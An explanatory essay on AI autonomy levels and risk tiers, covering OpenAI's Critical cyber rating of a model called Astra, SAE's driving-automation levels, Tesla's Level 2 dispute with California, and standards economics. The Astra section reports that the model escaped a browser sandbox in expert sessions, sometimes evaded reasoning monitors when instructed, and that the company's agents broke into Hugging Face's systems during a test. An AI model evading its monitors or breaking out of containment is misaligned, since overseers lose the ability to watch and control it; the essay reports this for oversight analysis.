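# Competing scales for AI autonomy and risk: why they multiply and what they do to oversight

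## What autonomy levels and risk tiers are, and how they create duties

AI companies, researchers, standards bodies and governments sort AI systems into ordered classes. Autonomy levels rank systems by how much they do without a human directing or approving it. Risk tiers group systems by how much harm they could do, and usually attach duties to each group. A scheme is a published set of levels or tiers, together with the rules for placing systems in them. Many schemes are in use at once, and they measure different things, so a system can rank high on one and low on another. Nobody has the authority to pick one scheme for everyone.

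In the summer of 2026, OpenAI placed a model in the top tier of its own cybersecurity scale for the first time. The model, Astra, was still in development. OpenAI first announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that after a few days of strong test results it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the top tier, Critical. It had rated earlier models one step lower, at High. OpenAI tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

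OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the firm rating on September 1. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also put together a new set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working through these, Astra found and used two more flaws that were previously unknown. In sessions led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine.

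Several safeguards came with the rating. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and its release. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In a test that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated monitors now read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task midway, and only a small group of testers got access to the advanced hacking abilities at first. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with its *Safety overview* (2026), which reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Monitoring is therefore less dependable for Astra than for its predecessor, although Astra needs it more.

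### The four parts of a scheme

Astra's rating depended on four things that are part of any scheme: the property being measured, the cut-points that divide that property into classes, whoever assigns the class, and the consequences of being in that class.

The property the Astra rating measures is a model's ability to carry out or assist cyber operations. The rating is based on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a safety framework, meaning a company's published policy on which abilities call for stronger safeguards and what it will do when a model has them. The framework has separate scales for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to "severe harm", defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For example, a model that helped swindlers take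 a thousand dollars from each of a million people would do a billion dollars of damage, which is below this threshold, though OpenAI has other measures for smaller harms.

The cut-points are written descriptions, so someone has to decide what words like "many" and "reasonably" mean. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in "many" well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and execute a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. High covers, among other things, automated attacks on targets that are only "reasonably hardened".

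Companies also have to decide what to do while it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called ASL-3, before it had determined whether the model needed them. Its policy requires these protections unless the company has established that the model is far enough below the threshold, so they can apply before a model reaches it. Another company with the same written threshold would act months later if it waited for proof that the model had reached it.

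OpenAI assigns the class itself. A group of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. Top management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Who assigns the class matters more the vaguer the cut-points are, because a plain numerical threshold leaves little to decide.

The duties attached to a class range from a halt in development to nothing. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards before release. At Critical, it also requires them during development, and it committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The pause in August covered only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls. Whether OpenAI's commitment required a halt at that point depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold. Not every precaution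 came from the tier. OpenAI also stopped some frontier training for two weeks because its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a hacking test.

*J3016* (2021), the scale of driving automation from the engineering society SAE International, is at the other extreme. It sets no requirements, and SAE warns readers not to call a feature "unsafe" because it misses a level. A level of this kind creates a duty only once a law, contract or company policy refers to it.

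### Levels, tiers and thresholds

A threshold is a line; a level or tier is the space between two lines. The kinds that matter most for AI are these:

- An autonomy level describes who does what. At SAE's Level 3 the car drives itself under set conditions and the person need not watch the road but must take over when asked, while at Level 4 nobody needs to stand ready.
- A capability threshold is a stated ability of a model which, once reached, requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Critical line for hacking is one.
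- A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a law applies. In the European Union the line for extra safety and security duties is 10^25 operations, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.
- A risk tier is a class of systems grouped by possible harm, usually with duties attached, such as the "high-risk" systems of the EU's AI Act, whose remaining risk must be acceptable.

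It is safer to check what property a scheme measures than to rely on its name. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that OpenAI at first used "risk thresholds" for thresholds defined by a model's abilities. They also note that the AI Act's risk categories are not based on any stated likelihood or severity of harm. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the EU's code of practice for the largest models requires companies to define "risk tiers" by what a model can do.

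### Ability and expected harm

A risk threshold, as Koessler and colleagues define it, limits harm directly. For example, a model might be allowed to raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries have set limits like this for decades. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

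Expected harm is the probability of an event times the damage it would cause, added up over all the events of concern. In an invented example, a model raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by 0.01 percentage points, which adds $10 million a year in expected damage. If safeguards stop nine in ten such attacks, the added expected damage falls to $1 million a year. The model's capabilities have not changed, so a capability threshold would not reflect the reduction in risk. By the same logic, a weaker model without safeguards can be more dangerous to release than a stronger model with them.

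Companies mostly use capability thresholds, mainly because they can test for abilities but cannot yet estimate harm with any confidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that AI lacks aviation's long records and well-understood ways of failing. Koessler and colleagues add that a company facing a risk threshold has a reason to produce low estimates. Still, they see two advantages in risk thresholds. Harm can be measured in common units, so a company can hold hacking and bioweapons to the same standard, whereas capability thresholds set separately for each ability may tolerate far more danger in one field than in another. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder to decide afterward that whatever risk turned up is acceptable. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then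 relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

Training compute is one step further from harm than capability is. More computation has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage, but neither relationship is dependable. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a compute threshold can miss a small dangerous model and can overload evaluators with large harmless ones. Its advantage is that developers know how much compute a model will use early, often before training starts. The Forum and Koessler and colleagues would both use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

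### Why the numbers only give an order

Schemes often number their classes, which tempts people to do arithmetic with the numbers. Psychologists have long asked how much arithmetic such numbers support. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. The numbers on a nominal scale, such as those on football shirts, are only names and can be swapped freely. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, gives a ranking, and its numbers can be replaced by any others that keep that ranking. An interval scale, such as Celsius, adds equal steps. Only a ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful.

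Autonomy levels and risk tiers are ordinal, meaning that they rank systems but don't measure the distance between ranks. If Levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 are renamed 1, 8, 9 and 10, the ranking stays the same and no information is lost. But 4 is twice 2, while 10 is not twice 8, so the doubling was never a fact about the systems. Averages also depend on the labels. If one company has two products at Level 2 and another has one at Level 1 and one at Level 4, their averages are 2 and 2.5, and the second company looks more autonomous. With the new labels, the averages are 8 and 5.5, and the first company does. Stevens acknowledged that researchers often get useful results from such improper averages. The size of the error depends on how unequal the steps between levels are, and nobody knows this for AI levels.

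Compute is the exception, since 10^26 operations are ten times as many as 10^25. But that ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous the larger model is.

Comparing levels across scales is even harder. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit by a single formula because both measure temperature in equal steps. No such formula links SAE's Level 3 to Anthropic's ASL-3, because the two scales measure different properties. Even when two schemes measure roughly the same property, converting between them requires a crosswalk, which is a table or procedure that matches classes by their definitions, and some classes in one scheme will overlap more than one class in the other.

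SAE International calls its own levels "nominal, rather than ordinal". In Stevens's terms that seems too strong, since swapping 3 and 4 would lose the information about who has to respond when something fails. But SAE is right that a higher level does not mean a better or more advanced system. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that handles mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer. The levels rank systems only by the property the scheme measures, so a higher autonomy level need not mean more danger.

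### Accountability and the four tasks of oversight

A duty attached to a tier does little if nobody can make the developer answer for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives the standard account of what that requires. It defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be as informal as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. But if no consequences are possible, Bovens argues, the actor is only supplying information.

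Bovens had public bodies in mind, but the definition also applies to companies, and it is demanding. OpenAI's posts about Astra gave a good deal of information, but by themselves they provided only transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability and not a substitute for it. In publishing them, OpenAI was not answering to a particular forum with a right to question it. The Frontier Model Forum holds that setting thresholds helps to create accountability. This is only partly right, because a threshold gives a forum in Bovens's sense a standard to judge by but does not supply the forum or the consequences.

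If accountability requires an explanation, a judgement and consequences, then anyone who uses autonomy levels and risk tiers to oversee AI developers must determine whether a system has crossed a threshold, compare companies, impose consequences, and correct the scheme.

How easily someone can check whether a system has crossed a threshold depends on the property measured and the cut-points chosen. An inspector with the training records can check a compute threshold by arithmetic. Astra's rating rested partly on a private test set and on expert sessions, which an outsider cannot easily rerun. SAE says that no complete set of tests could establish a driving automation feature's level, so the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do.

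Bovens's definition needs only one actor, but judging that actor can require comparing it with others. With a technology this new, a forum often has no better standard for one developer's conduct than what other developers do, and ordinal scales with different cut-points give it little basis for comparison. Bovens describes a related difficulty, the "problem of many eyes", in which an organisation answers to several forums, each with its own criteria. This accounts for some of the variety in AI schemes, since a regulator, a customer and an insurer have reason to care about different properties.

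Whether a classification has consequences depends on who assigns it and what follows from it. A company that rates its own models can avoid duties by rating those models low. OpenAI instead rated Astra high and accepted a delay. This is evidence that self-rating can bind a company, but it is only one case, and the account is OpenAI's own.

Schemes can be wrong or become outdated, and somebody has to correct them. Learning is one of the three standards by which Bovens would assess any accountability arrangement. OpenAI revised its own scheme in 2025 by splitting up a category called Model Autonomy. It kept self-improvement among the abilities it tracks closely and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list for further research. ExploitBench also needs attention because one model scores 100% on it, so it cannot show that the next model is more capable. Having several schemes may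 make errors easier to find. When two schemes place a boundary differently, the cases that fall between the two boundaries are evidence about which one is wrong, and a single common scale would produce no such cases.

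## The driving-automation levels: how one scale won and what its critics found

Driving automation had three competing scales at the start of 2014. Within a few years one of them, SAE International's J3016, had become the common reference for carmakers and regulators. All three described the same cars, so their disagreements are easy to see. J3016 has also been in use long enough for critics to find its faults.

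### Three scales for the same cars

BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, went first. Its expert group was studying how automation would change a driver's legal duties, and it described five categories, in German in 2012 and in English in 2013. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published five numbered levels in 2013. SAE International issued the first edition of J3016 in January 2014, with six. They line up roughly as follows:

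| Who does what | BASt | NHTSA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person does all the driving | Driver only | 0 | 0 |
| The car steers or controls speed | Assisted | 1 | 1 |
| The car does both, and the person watches the road | Partially automated | 2 | 2 |
| The car drives, and the person must take over when asked | Highly automated | 3 | 3 |
| The car drives under set conditions and can stop safely by itself | Fully automated | 3 or 4 | 4 |
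| The car drives anywhere a person could | No category | 4 | 5 |

The rows don't show some mismatches between the scales. NHTSA counted electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, as Level 1 automation. SAE International excludes it because it acts only briefly, so a car with no other automation is at SAE's Level 0.

At the top of the scales, "full" automation had three meanings. BASt's fully automated car could bring itself to a safe stop if the driver ignored a request to take over, but it drove itself only in the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA's Level 4 car drove itself for an entire trip. SAE reserved "full" for a car that could drive itself anywhere. A feature that works only on motorways and can always stop safely on its own would have been fully automated under BASt's scale and Level 4 under SAE's, but it fits NHTSA's Level 3 better, because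 someone has to drive the rest of the trip. A law that used "Level 4" without naming a scale would have been ambiguous.

### How J3016 became the common scale

J3016 won partly because it incorporated a rival scale. SAE's task force reviewed the BASt report, discussed it with the institute and, by SAE International's account, largely adopted its levels. It added a sixth, renamed the levels and wrote supporting definitions. The international carmakers' association, OICA, then also adopted the BASt levels and aligned them with SAE's, including the sixth. People who used the German categories could switch to SAE's numbers with little trouble.

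In September 2016, NHTSA dropped its own scale and used SAE's levels in its first federal policy on automated vehicles. Because the regulator and the carmakers now used the same numbers, anyone drafting a new rule or contract had a reason to use them too. In 2018 SAE formed a joint working group with ISO, the international standards organisation, and in 2021 the two bodies published technically equivalent versions of the revised text.

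The levels also entered California law. The state's 2012 statute on autonomous vehicles predates J3016 and defines them without levels, but the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later added the levels by regulation. Its deployment rules, which Justia's *California Code of Regulations* reproduces, count a vehicle as autonomous if it meets SAE's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. SAE recommends against the word "autonomous" because some people use it for any automation and others only for Level 5.

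### How to place a feature on the scale

J3016 starts by defining the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The task excludes choosing the destination and route.

A feature's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its maker designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. When the car is about to leave those conditions, or something breaks, it needs a *fallback*. Either a person takes over the driving, or a person or the system brings the car to a stable stop, which SAE calls a *minimal risk condition*.

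Five questions then settle the level:

1. Does the feature continuously steer or control speed? If it does one of these, it is Level 1. Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is an example.
2. Does it do both at once? If so, and the driver still has to watch the road, it is Level 2.
3. Does it also watch the road and respond to events, so that it performs the whole driving task? Then it is at least Level 3.
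4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever one is necessary? Then it is at least Level 4.
5. Can it do all this wherever a typical driver could? Then it is Level 5.

A feature that drives the car in motorway traffic jams reaches the edge of its domain when the traffic clears, and then prompts the person to drive. If safety depends on the person responding, the feature is Level 3. If the car will always stop safely by itself when nobody responds, the feature is Level 4, even if the two versions behave identically in the jam.

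A Level 3 feature keeps driving for at least several seconds after it signals the person to take over. The person must respond to that signal and also notice obvious failures that the car does not report, such as a broken suspension.

Each level describes a feature rather than a whole car, so one car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. SAE International acknowledges that how much a feature does and where it can do it are independent, and that it combined them in a single set of levels for simplicity. Outside Levels 0 and 5, an accurate description therefore has to give both the level and the domain in which the feature can operate.

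A level reflects what the maker designed the feature to do rather than test results. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving still counts as the "fallback-ready user". A Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle does not drop to Level 4. A prototype intended to be Level 4 is still Level 4 while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene.

*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, describes a level together with a domain as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. This is a good description, and it also shows why a level is hard to verify: the maker holds most of the evidence of what it intended.

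### The duties that begin at Level 3

American regulators have attached many duties to J3016's levels. In 2021 NHTSA issued a standing order that required companies to report crashes in which driving automation was on at the time or shortly before. The order covered Levels 2 to 5 but left out most minor crashes at Level 2.

California draws a sharper line between Level 2 features, which need no autonomous-vehicle permit, and systems at Level 3 and above. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the stages for the higher levels. The maker tests first with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to put the vehicles into commercial use. Each stage of testing requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The maker also has to submit a safety case, a structured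 argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Once the vehicles are on the road, police can send the maker a notice when one of them breaks a traffic law, and the DMV can limit the size of the fleet or where and how fast it drives.

The distinction between Level 3 and the levels above it also affects what applicants must report to regulators. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires every applicant to submit its test mileage, its hard-braking events and copies of the crash reports it sent to NHTSA. Level 3 applicants must also report failures that kept the system from driving reliably, while Level 4 and 5 applicants must report cases in which a vehicle became immobilised. This difference follows from the level definitions, because a person has to take over quickly when a Level 3 feature fails, whereas a Level 4 vehicle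 that fails with nobody at the wheel may block the road.

None of these California requirements applies to a Level 2 feature, however capable. A company whose feature is near the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 has a strong incentive to call it Level 2, and under J3016 the company assigns the level itself.

### Tesla's city-driving feature

In 2020 Tesla began a pilot of City Streets, software that could steer, stop and turn on ordinary urban roads. It was part of a package that Tesla sold as "Full Self-Driving". If the feature was Level 3 or higher, Tesla needed a permit to test it in California.

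Tesla told the DMV that its "Full Self-Driving" software was Level 2. According to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), the company wrote in November 2020 that the software could not recognise or respond to static objects, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather or unmapped roads, among other things. In December it wrote that the finished version would also be Level 2. In the same letter, quoted by the news site The Deep Dive, Tesla said it did not expect any change that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT [dynamic driving task] to the system".

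Meanwhile Elon Musk, the chief executive, was talking publicly about reaching Level 5. Tesla told the DMV at a meeting on March 9, 2021 that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", according to a DMV memo quoted in Inquirer's *Tesla tells regulator that self-driving cars may not be achieved*. Tesla could not say whether it would reach Level 5 by the end of the year. Emails released by the California DMV (2021) show that the department followed up in April with a letter putting on record that, whatever Tesla's public messaging, the company had described City Streets as Level 2 and would seek permits before operating anything at Level 3 or above.

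The list of things the software could not handle is good evidence that Level 2 was the right answer. Someone had to watch the road for emergency vehicles, and a feature that needs this fails the third question above. But in J3016, SAE International also says it is incorrect to call a Level 4 prototype Level 2 just because a test driver supervises it. If Tesla meant to turn this same software into a Level 5 feature, the cars on the road were arguably Level 5 prototypes with customers as test drivers.

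Tesla's statement about the final release answered this objection, because it meant that City Streets was a Level 2 product in its own right and that anything more advanced would be a different feature. Testing the car could not have settled the matter, since a finished Level 2 feature and an unfinished Level 5 feature can behave identically.

The DMV did challenge Tesla's advertising. From May 2021, Tesla's marketing used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed accusations in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. Mexico Business News' *Tesla Faces 30-Day Sales Risk Over Autopilot Misleading Ads* quotes the judge, Juliet Cox, as finding that Tesla "misrepresented the level of automation currently available". Cox proposed suspending Tesla's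 manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each.

The California DMV accepted the findings on December 16, 2025, but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and on February 17, 2026, the DMV announced that it would not suspend Tesla (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

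Tesla's lawsuit against the DMV is dated February 13, four days before that announcement, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026). Tesla wants the court to overturn the finding that it advertised falsely, as heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* also reports.

Customers have separately sued Tesla over its self-driving claims. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The customers then asked the full court to let the class action go ahead, Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports.

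The Level 2 label kept Tesla out of the permit system, but it also made the advertising hard to defend, because the DMV's case was that these cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. Tesla could not easily tell the regulator that the driver was driving while telling buyers that the driver had nothing to do. Still, the state took nearly five years from the first of these advertisements to get the names changed, and no suspension of Tesla's sales took effect.

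California has since stopped letting the manufacturer's own label settle a vehicle's level. The testing rules it adopted in April 2026, the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, cover vehicles that are "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Levels 3 to 5. To decide whether a vehicle qualifies, the DMV may use any relevant information, including demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other agencies and media coverage. A chief executive's public predictions could now count as evidence of the goal. The DMV still has to work out what a company intends, which would be hard if the company sells a feature as Level 2 while promising that updates will make it Level 4.

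### The trouble with Level 3

Level 3 has drawn the most technical criticism, because it depends on a person who may have stopped paying attention. The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki (稲垣, 2018) points out in *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* ("Automated driving for what? Automated driving for whom?") that a car at 120 km/h travels 333 metres in ten seconds. In that time, someone who was reading has to look up, understand the traffic and take control.

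Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote one of the earliest scales of automation in 1978, compared four ways for a car to ask for help:

- In the basic version, which they take from J3016, the car gives the driver a fixed time to take over and then switches its automation off, whether or not the driver has responded.
- In the second, the car keeps driving until the driver has taken over, and brings itself to a safe stop if that never happens.
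- In the third, the driver can refuse, in which case the car stops safely, but if the driver does nothing, the automation switches off.
- In the fourth, the automation switches off almost immediately after the request.

Their comparison uses expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over in time, *a* the value of a successful takeover, *b* the value of the car stopping itself, and *c* the harm from a moving car that nobody controls. The basic request is worth *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*. A request from a car that keeps driving is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The second is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive unless drivers always respond. In the full ranking, the car that keeps driving comes first, the one that accepts a refusal second, the basic version third and the immediate switch-off last.

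The argument assumes that drivers respond equally often to the first three kinds of request. They might not, because drivers who know the car will stop safely without them have less reason to hurry. With invented values of 10 for *a*, 8 for *b* and 100 for *c*, and drivers who respond 95% of the time, the basic request is worth 4.5 and the better design 9.9. Even if the safety net cut the response rate to 50%, the better design would be worth 9. The conclusion is therefore fairly robust if the car can find somewhere safe to stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway could make *b* negative.

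The comparison also revealed a gap in the scale. In the best of the four designs, the car asked for help and coped if none came. This design matched Level 4 in the 2014 edition of J3016, as well as BASt's "fully automated" category. In the 2016 edition, a Level 4 car had to manage without needing anyone's help, while a Level 3 car still relied on the driver, so the design no longer fitted either level, though the level names had barely changed. Inagaki argues that SAE should either insert a level between 3 and 4 or widen Level 3.

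SAE International's 2021 edition partly answers this with the example of a Level 4 motorway feature that alerts the person before the motorway ends and stops the car safely if the person is asleep. SAE does not count the alert as a request to intervene, because safety does not depend on the person responding. A car is therefore Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it sometimes cannot reach safety without the person's help.

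That closes most of the gap, but it leaves Level 3 very broad. A car that can stop itself safely in 99 emergencies out of 100 is at the same level as one that never can, and SAE forbids calling the better one a "partial" Level 4. Some Level 3 cars have a backup that stops them in their lane if the person never responds, but SAE treats this as a separate function that does not affect the level. Level 4 is also broad, since it would include a car that pulled over every kilometre and waited for its owner to wake up.

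Inagaki also worries about cameras that check whether the driver is paying attention. At Level 2, they can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road, but not that their mind is. At Level 3, the driver is allowed to look away, so it is unclear what the camera should warn about.

### What people take the numbers to mean

Other critics object to numbering the levels at all. Social researchers who spent three years interviewing developers of self-driving cars concluded that the scale now serves those developers better than it serves the public. Six numbered steps ending in "full" automation suggest that every step up is progress and that Level 5 is the goal. This helps companies present themselves as leading a race, but it does little to help a city decide which vehicles would be useful on its streets, because the levels don't account for roads, infrastructure or other road users.

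The critics' best example is Level 4. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles on their own track at Heathrow Airport have both been labelled Level 4, although they have little in common. London's Victoria line has run automatically since 1968, which was possible that early largely because a railway tunnel is a controlled place. Where a vehicle can drive often matters more than its level, but J3016 leaves that to a separate description, which people tend to omit.

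The same researchers object to how SAE classifies prototypes. A car with a safety driver has the risks of shared control, including a bored human who has to react suddenly, whatever its maker plans to build later. They argue that such a car should count as Level 3 at most until it can operate without the driver. SAE's rule helps engineers by keeping a product's label stable throughout development, but someone who wants to know how dangerous today's test is needs a label based on how the car operates now.

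This critique has better evidence about how people talk about the levels than about what the levels have caused. Companies were racing to build driverless cars before J3016 existed, and no comparison shows that they would have built different vehicles under a different scale.

SAE replies that it wrote J3016 as a vocabulary for describing features, not as a ranking of merit. Critics have also used J3016 against the marketing of carmakers and suppliers, who often advertise "Level 2+", usually for a Level 2 feature with some extra abilities. In The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* (2021), the researcher Liza Dixon cites J3016 in calling such labels meaningless, and SAE does rule out fractional levels such as 2.5. The "plus" suggests that the car is nearly at Level 3, but the driver's job is unchanged and the company keeps the lighter duties of Level 2.

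But the defence that J3016 is only a tool for engineers is not fully convincing, because SAE International lists usefulness in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse" among its guiding principles. It also counts a "step-wise progression through the levels" among its improvements on the BASt scheme, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the numbers imply no order of merit. Inagaki suggests that "modes" would have been a better word than "levels".

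The American carmakers' association Auto Innovators (2022) complained to SAE of "persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers" over the difference between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5, especially over what the person in the driver's seat has to do. Carmakers have an interest in blaming the vocabulary, since their own product names are another likely cause. Still, if policymakers are confused too, the problem is not just careless buyers.

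*Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, from the MIT AgeLab, used surveys to test how accurately consumers could interpret SAE's six levels and a new set of categories written for them. The new set did better in some respects but not all. With both sets, people were best at telling the extremes apart, so the researchers propose two categories, "driving" and "riding".

Two categories would make Level 2 much clearer, because the person is driving. Level 3 fits neither category, because the person is not driving but, unlike a passenger, is not free to fall asleep. *Driving Automation Definitions* instead sorts trips by what the person will have to do: drive throughout, drive if prompted in order to stay safe, drive if prompted in order to reach the destination, or not drive at all. This keeps the distinction that matters at Level 3 and drops the numbers. However, the AgeLab's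 own categories had mixed results, so better wording may not be enough to make the middle of the scale easy to understand.

### What the common scale gained and what it fixed

With one scale, "Level 4" has a single definition that lawmakers can cite, and California can define the vehicles it regulates by referring to a published document. Tesla and the DMV disagreed about a lot, but they could argue in the same terms. Tesla had committed in writing to Level 2 and its definition, so the DMV could hold the company to both.

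The drawback is that later rules inherited J3016's choices, most importantly the line between Levels 2 and 3, where most of California's duties begin. The line is a sensible way to decide who is driving but a poor guide to danger, because a Level 2 feature stays below it even as improvements give the driver less to do and more reason to stop watching. A rule based on how often drivers fail to notice a problem would treat that feature differently, but J3016 has no category for it. People who write scales for AI agents have also copied the numbered format.

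Errors in the scale are also harder to correct once laws refer to it. California's earlier deployment rules adopted the 2021 edition of J3016 "as may be revised", so on their face they let a committee of engineers change who needed a permit. The definition in the 2026 testing rules names only the 2021 edition. This keeps the decision with the state, but if SAE moves a boundary, California's definition won't change until the DMV amends it, which could take a while. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the 2026 rules went through three rounds of public comment and became final a year after comment opened in April 2025.

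## Why rival standards end in one winner, a merger or lasting variety

J3016 displaced its rivals in under three years. The computer-security ratings of North America and Europe took most of the 1990s to merge, and coffee roasters still choose among several sustainability labels. Economists have studied such contests since the 1980s, mostly between machines such as typewriters, modems and video recorders. Their main results also apply to published scales, but rival scales can coexist more easily than rival machines.

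### Why users follow one another

The central idea is the network benefit, the extra value a user gets from a product or scheme because others use it too. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes three sources: a telephone is worth more when more people own one, a popular computer attracts more software, and a common make of car has more mechanics who can repair it. Rating schemes mostly resemble the computer, because if many developers use one scheme, more auditors learn it, more contracts refer to it, and there are more past ratings for comparison.

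In Katz and Shapiro's model, a customer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product, where *r* is what the product is worth to that customer on its own and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of a network with *y* users. Customers have to guess *y* before they buy, and Katz and Shapiro look for outcomes in which those guesses turn out to be right. If all the products work together, there is a single network and only one such outcome, in which the firms share the market equally. If the products are incompatible, there may be several. When customers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. With different expectations, several firms survive with the same costs and products as before, so quality alone cannot predict the winner.

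Katz and Shapiro also concluded that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when society would gain, because it lets their rivals' customers share the benefits of the large network. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. Firms as a group gain less from compatibility than society does, because part of the gain goes to customers.

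That last result matters a lot for AI scales because developers often choose the scale, while regulators, customers and the public get most of the benefit from comparing developers. A developer that would look bad in a comparison may prefer a situation where no one can compare.

Another early paper, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), asked when an industry will leave an old standard for a better one. If every firm knows that all the others prefer the new standard, they all move. The last firm to decide would follow the rest, so the firm before it can switch knowing that, and so on back to the first. But if firms are unsure what the others want, each may wait for someone else to go first, and the industry can stay with the old standard even though every firm would rather switch. Farrell and Saloner called this "excess inertia". Firms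 can solve it by talking to each other if they agree on which standard is better, but talking may not help if they disagree.

### A model with two schemes

A small model shows how strong the network benefit has to be before one scheme takes over. Suppose many companies choose between schemes A and B, and half prefer A and half prefer B. Each company values its preferred scheme at 3 and the other at 2. It also gains *b* times the share of other companies using the scheme it chooses, so *b* measures the strength of the network benefit.

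If a share *s* of the others use the company's favourite and the rest use the rival, the favourite is worth 3 + *bs* and the rival 2 + *b*(1 − *s*). The company drops its favourite when the rival is worth more, which happens when *s* is less than ½(1 − 1/*b*).

| Network benefit *b* | A company drops its favourite when the favourite's share falls below |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Never |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% |
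| 10 | 45% |

If *b* is 4 and scheme A's share has fallen to 35%, A is worth 4.4 to the companies that prefer it and B is worth 4.6, so those companies start switching to B. Each switch makes A less useful to those who remain, until everyone uses B. Economists call this tipping. If *b* is below 1, both schemes survive, because a company still gets 3 from its preferred scheme even if no one else uses it, and would get less than 3 from the rival even if every other company used it.

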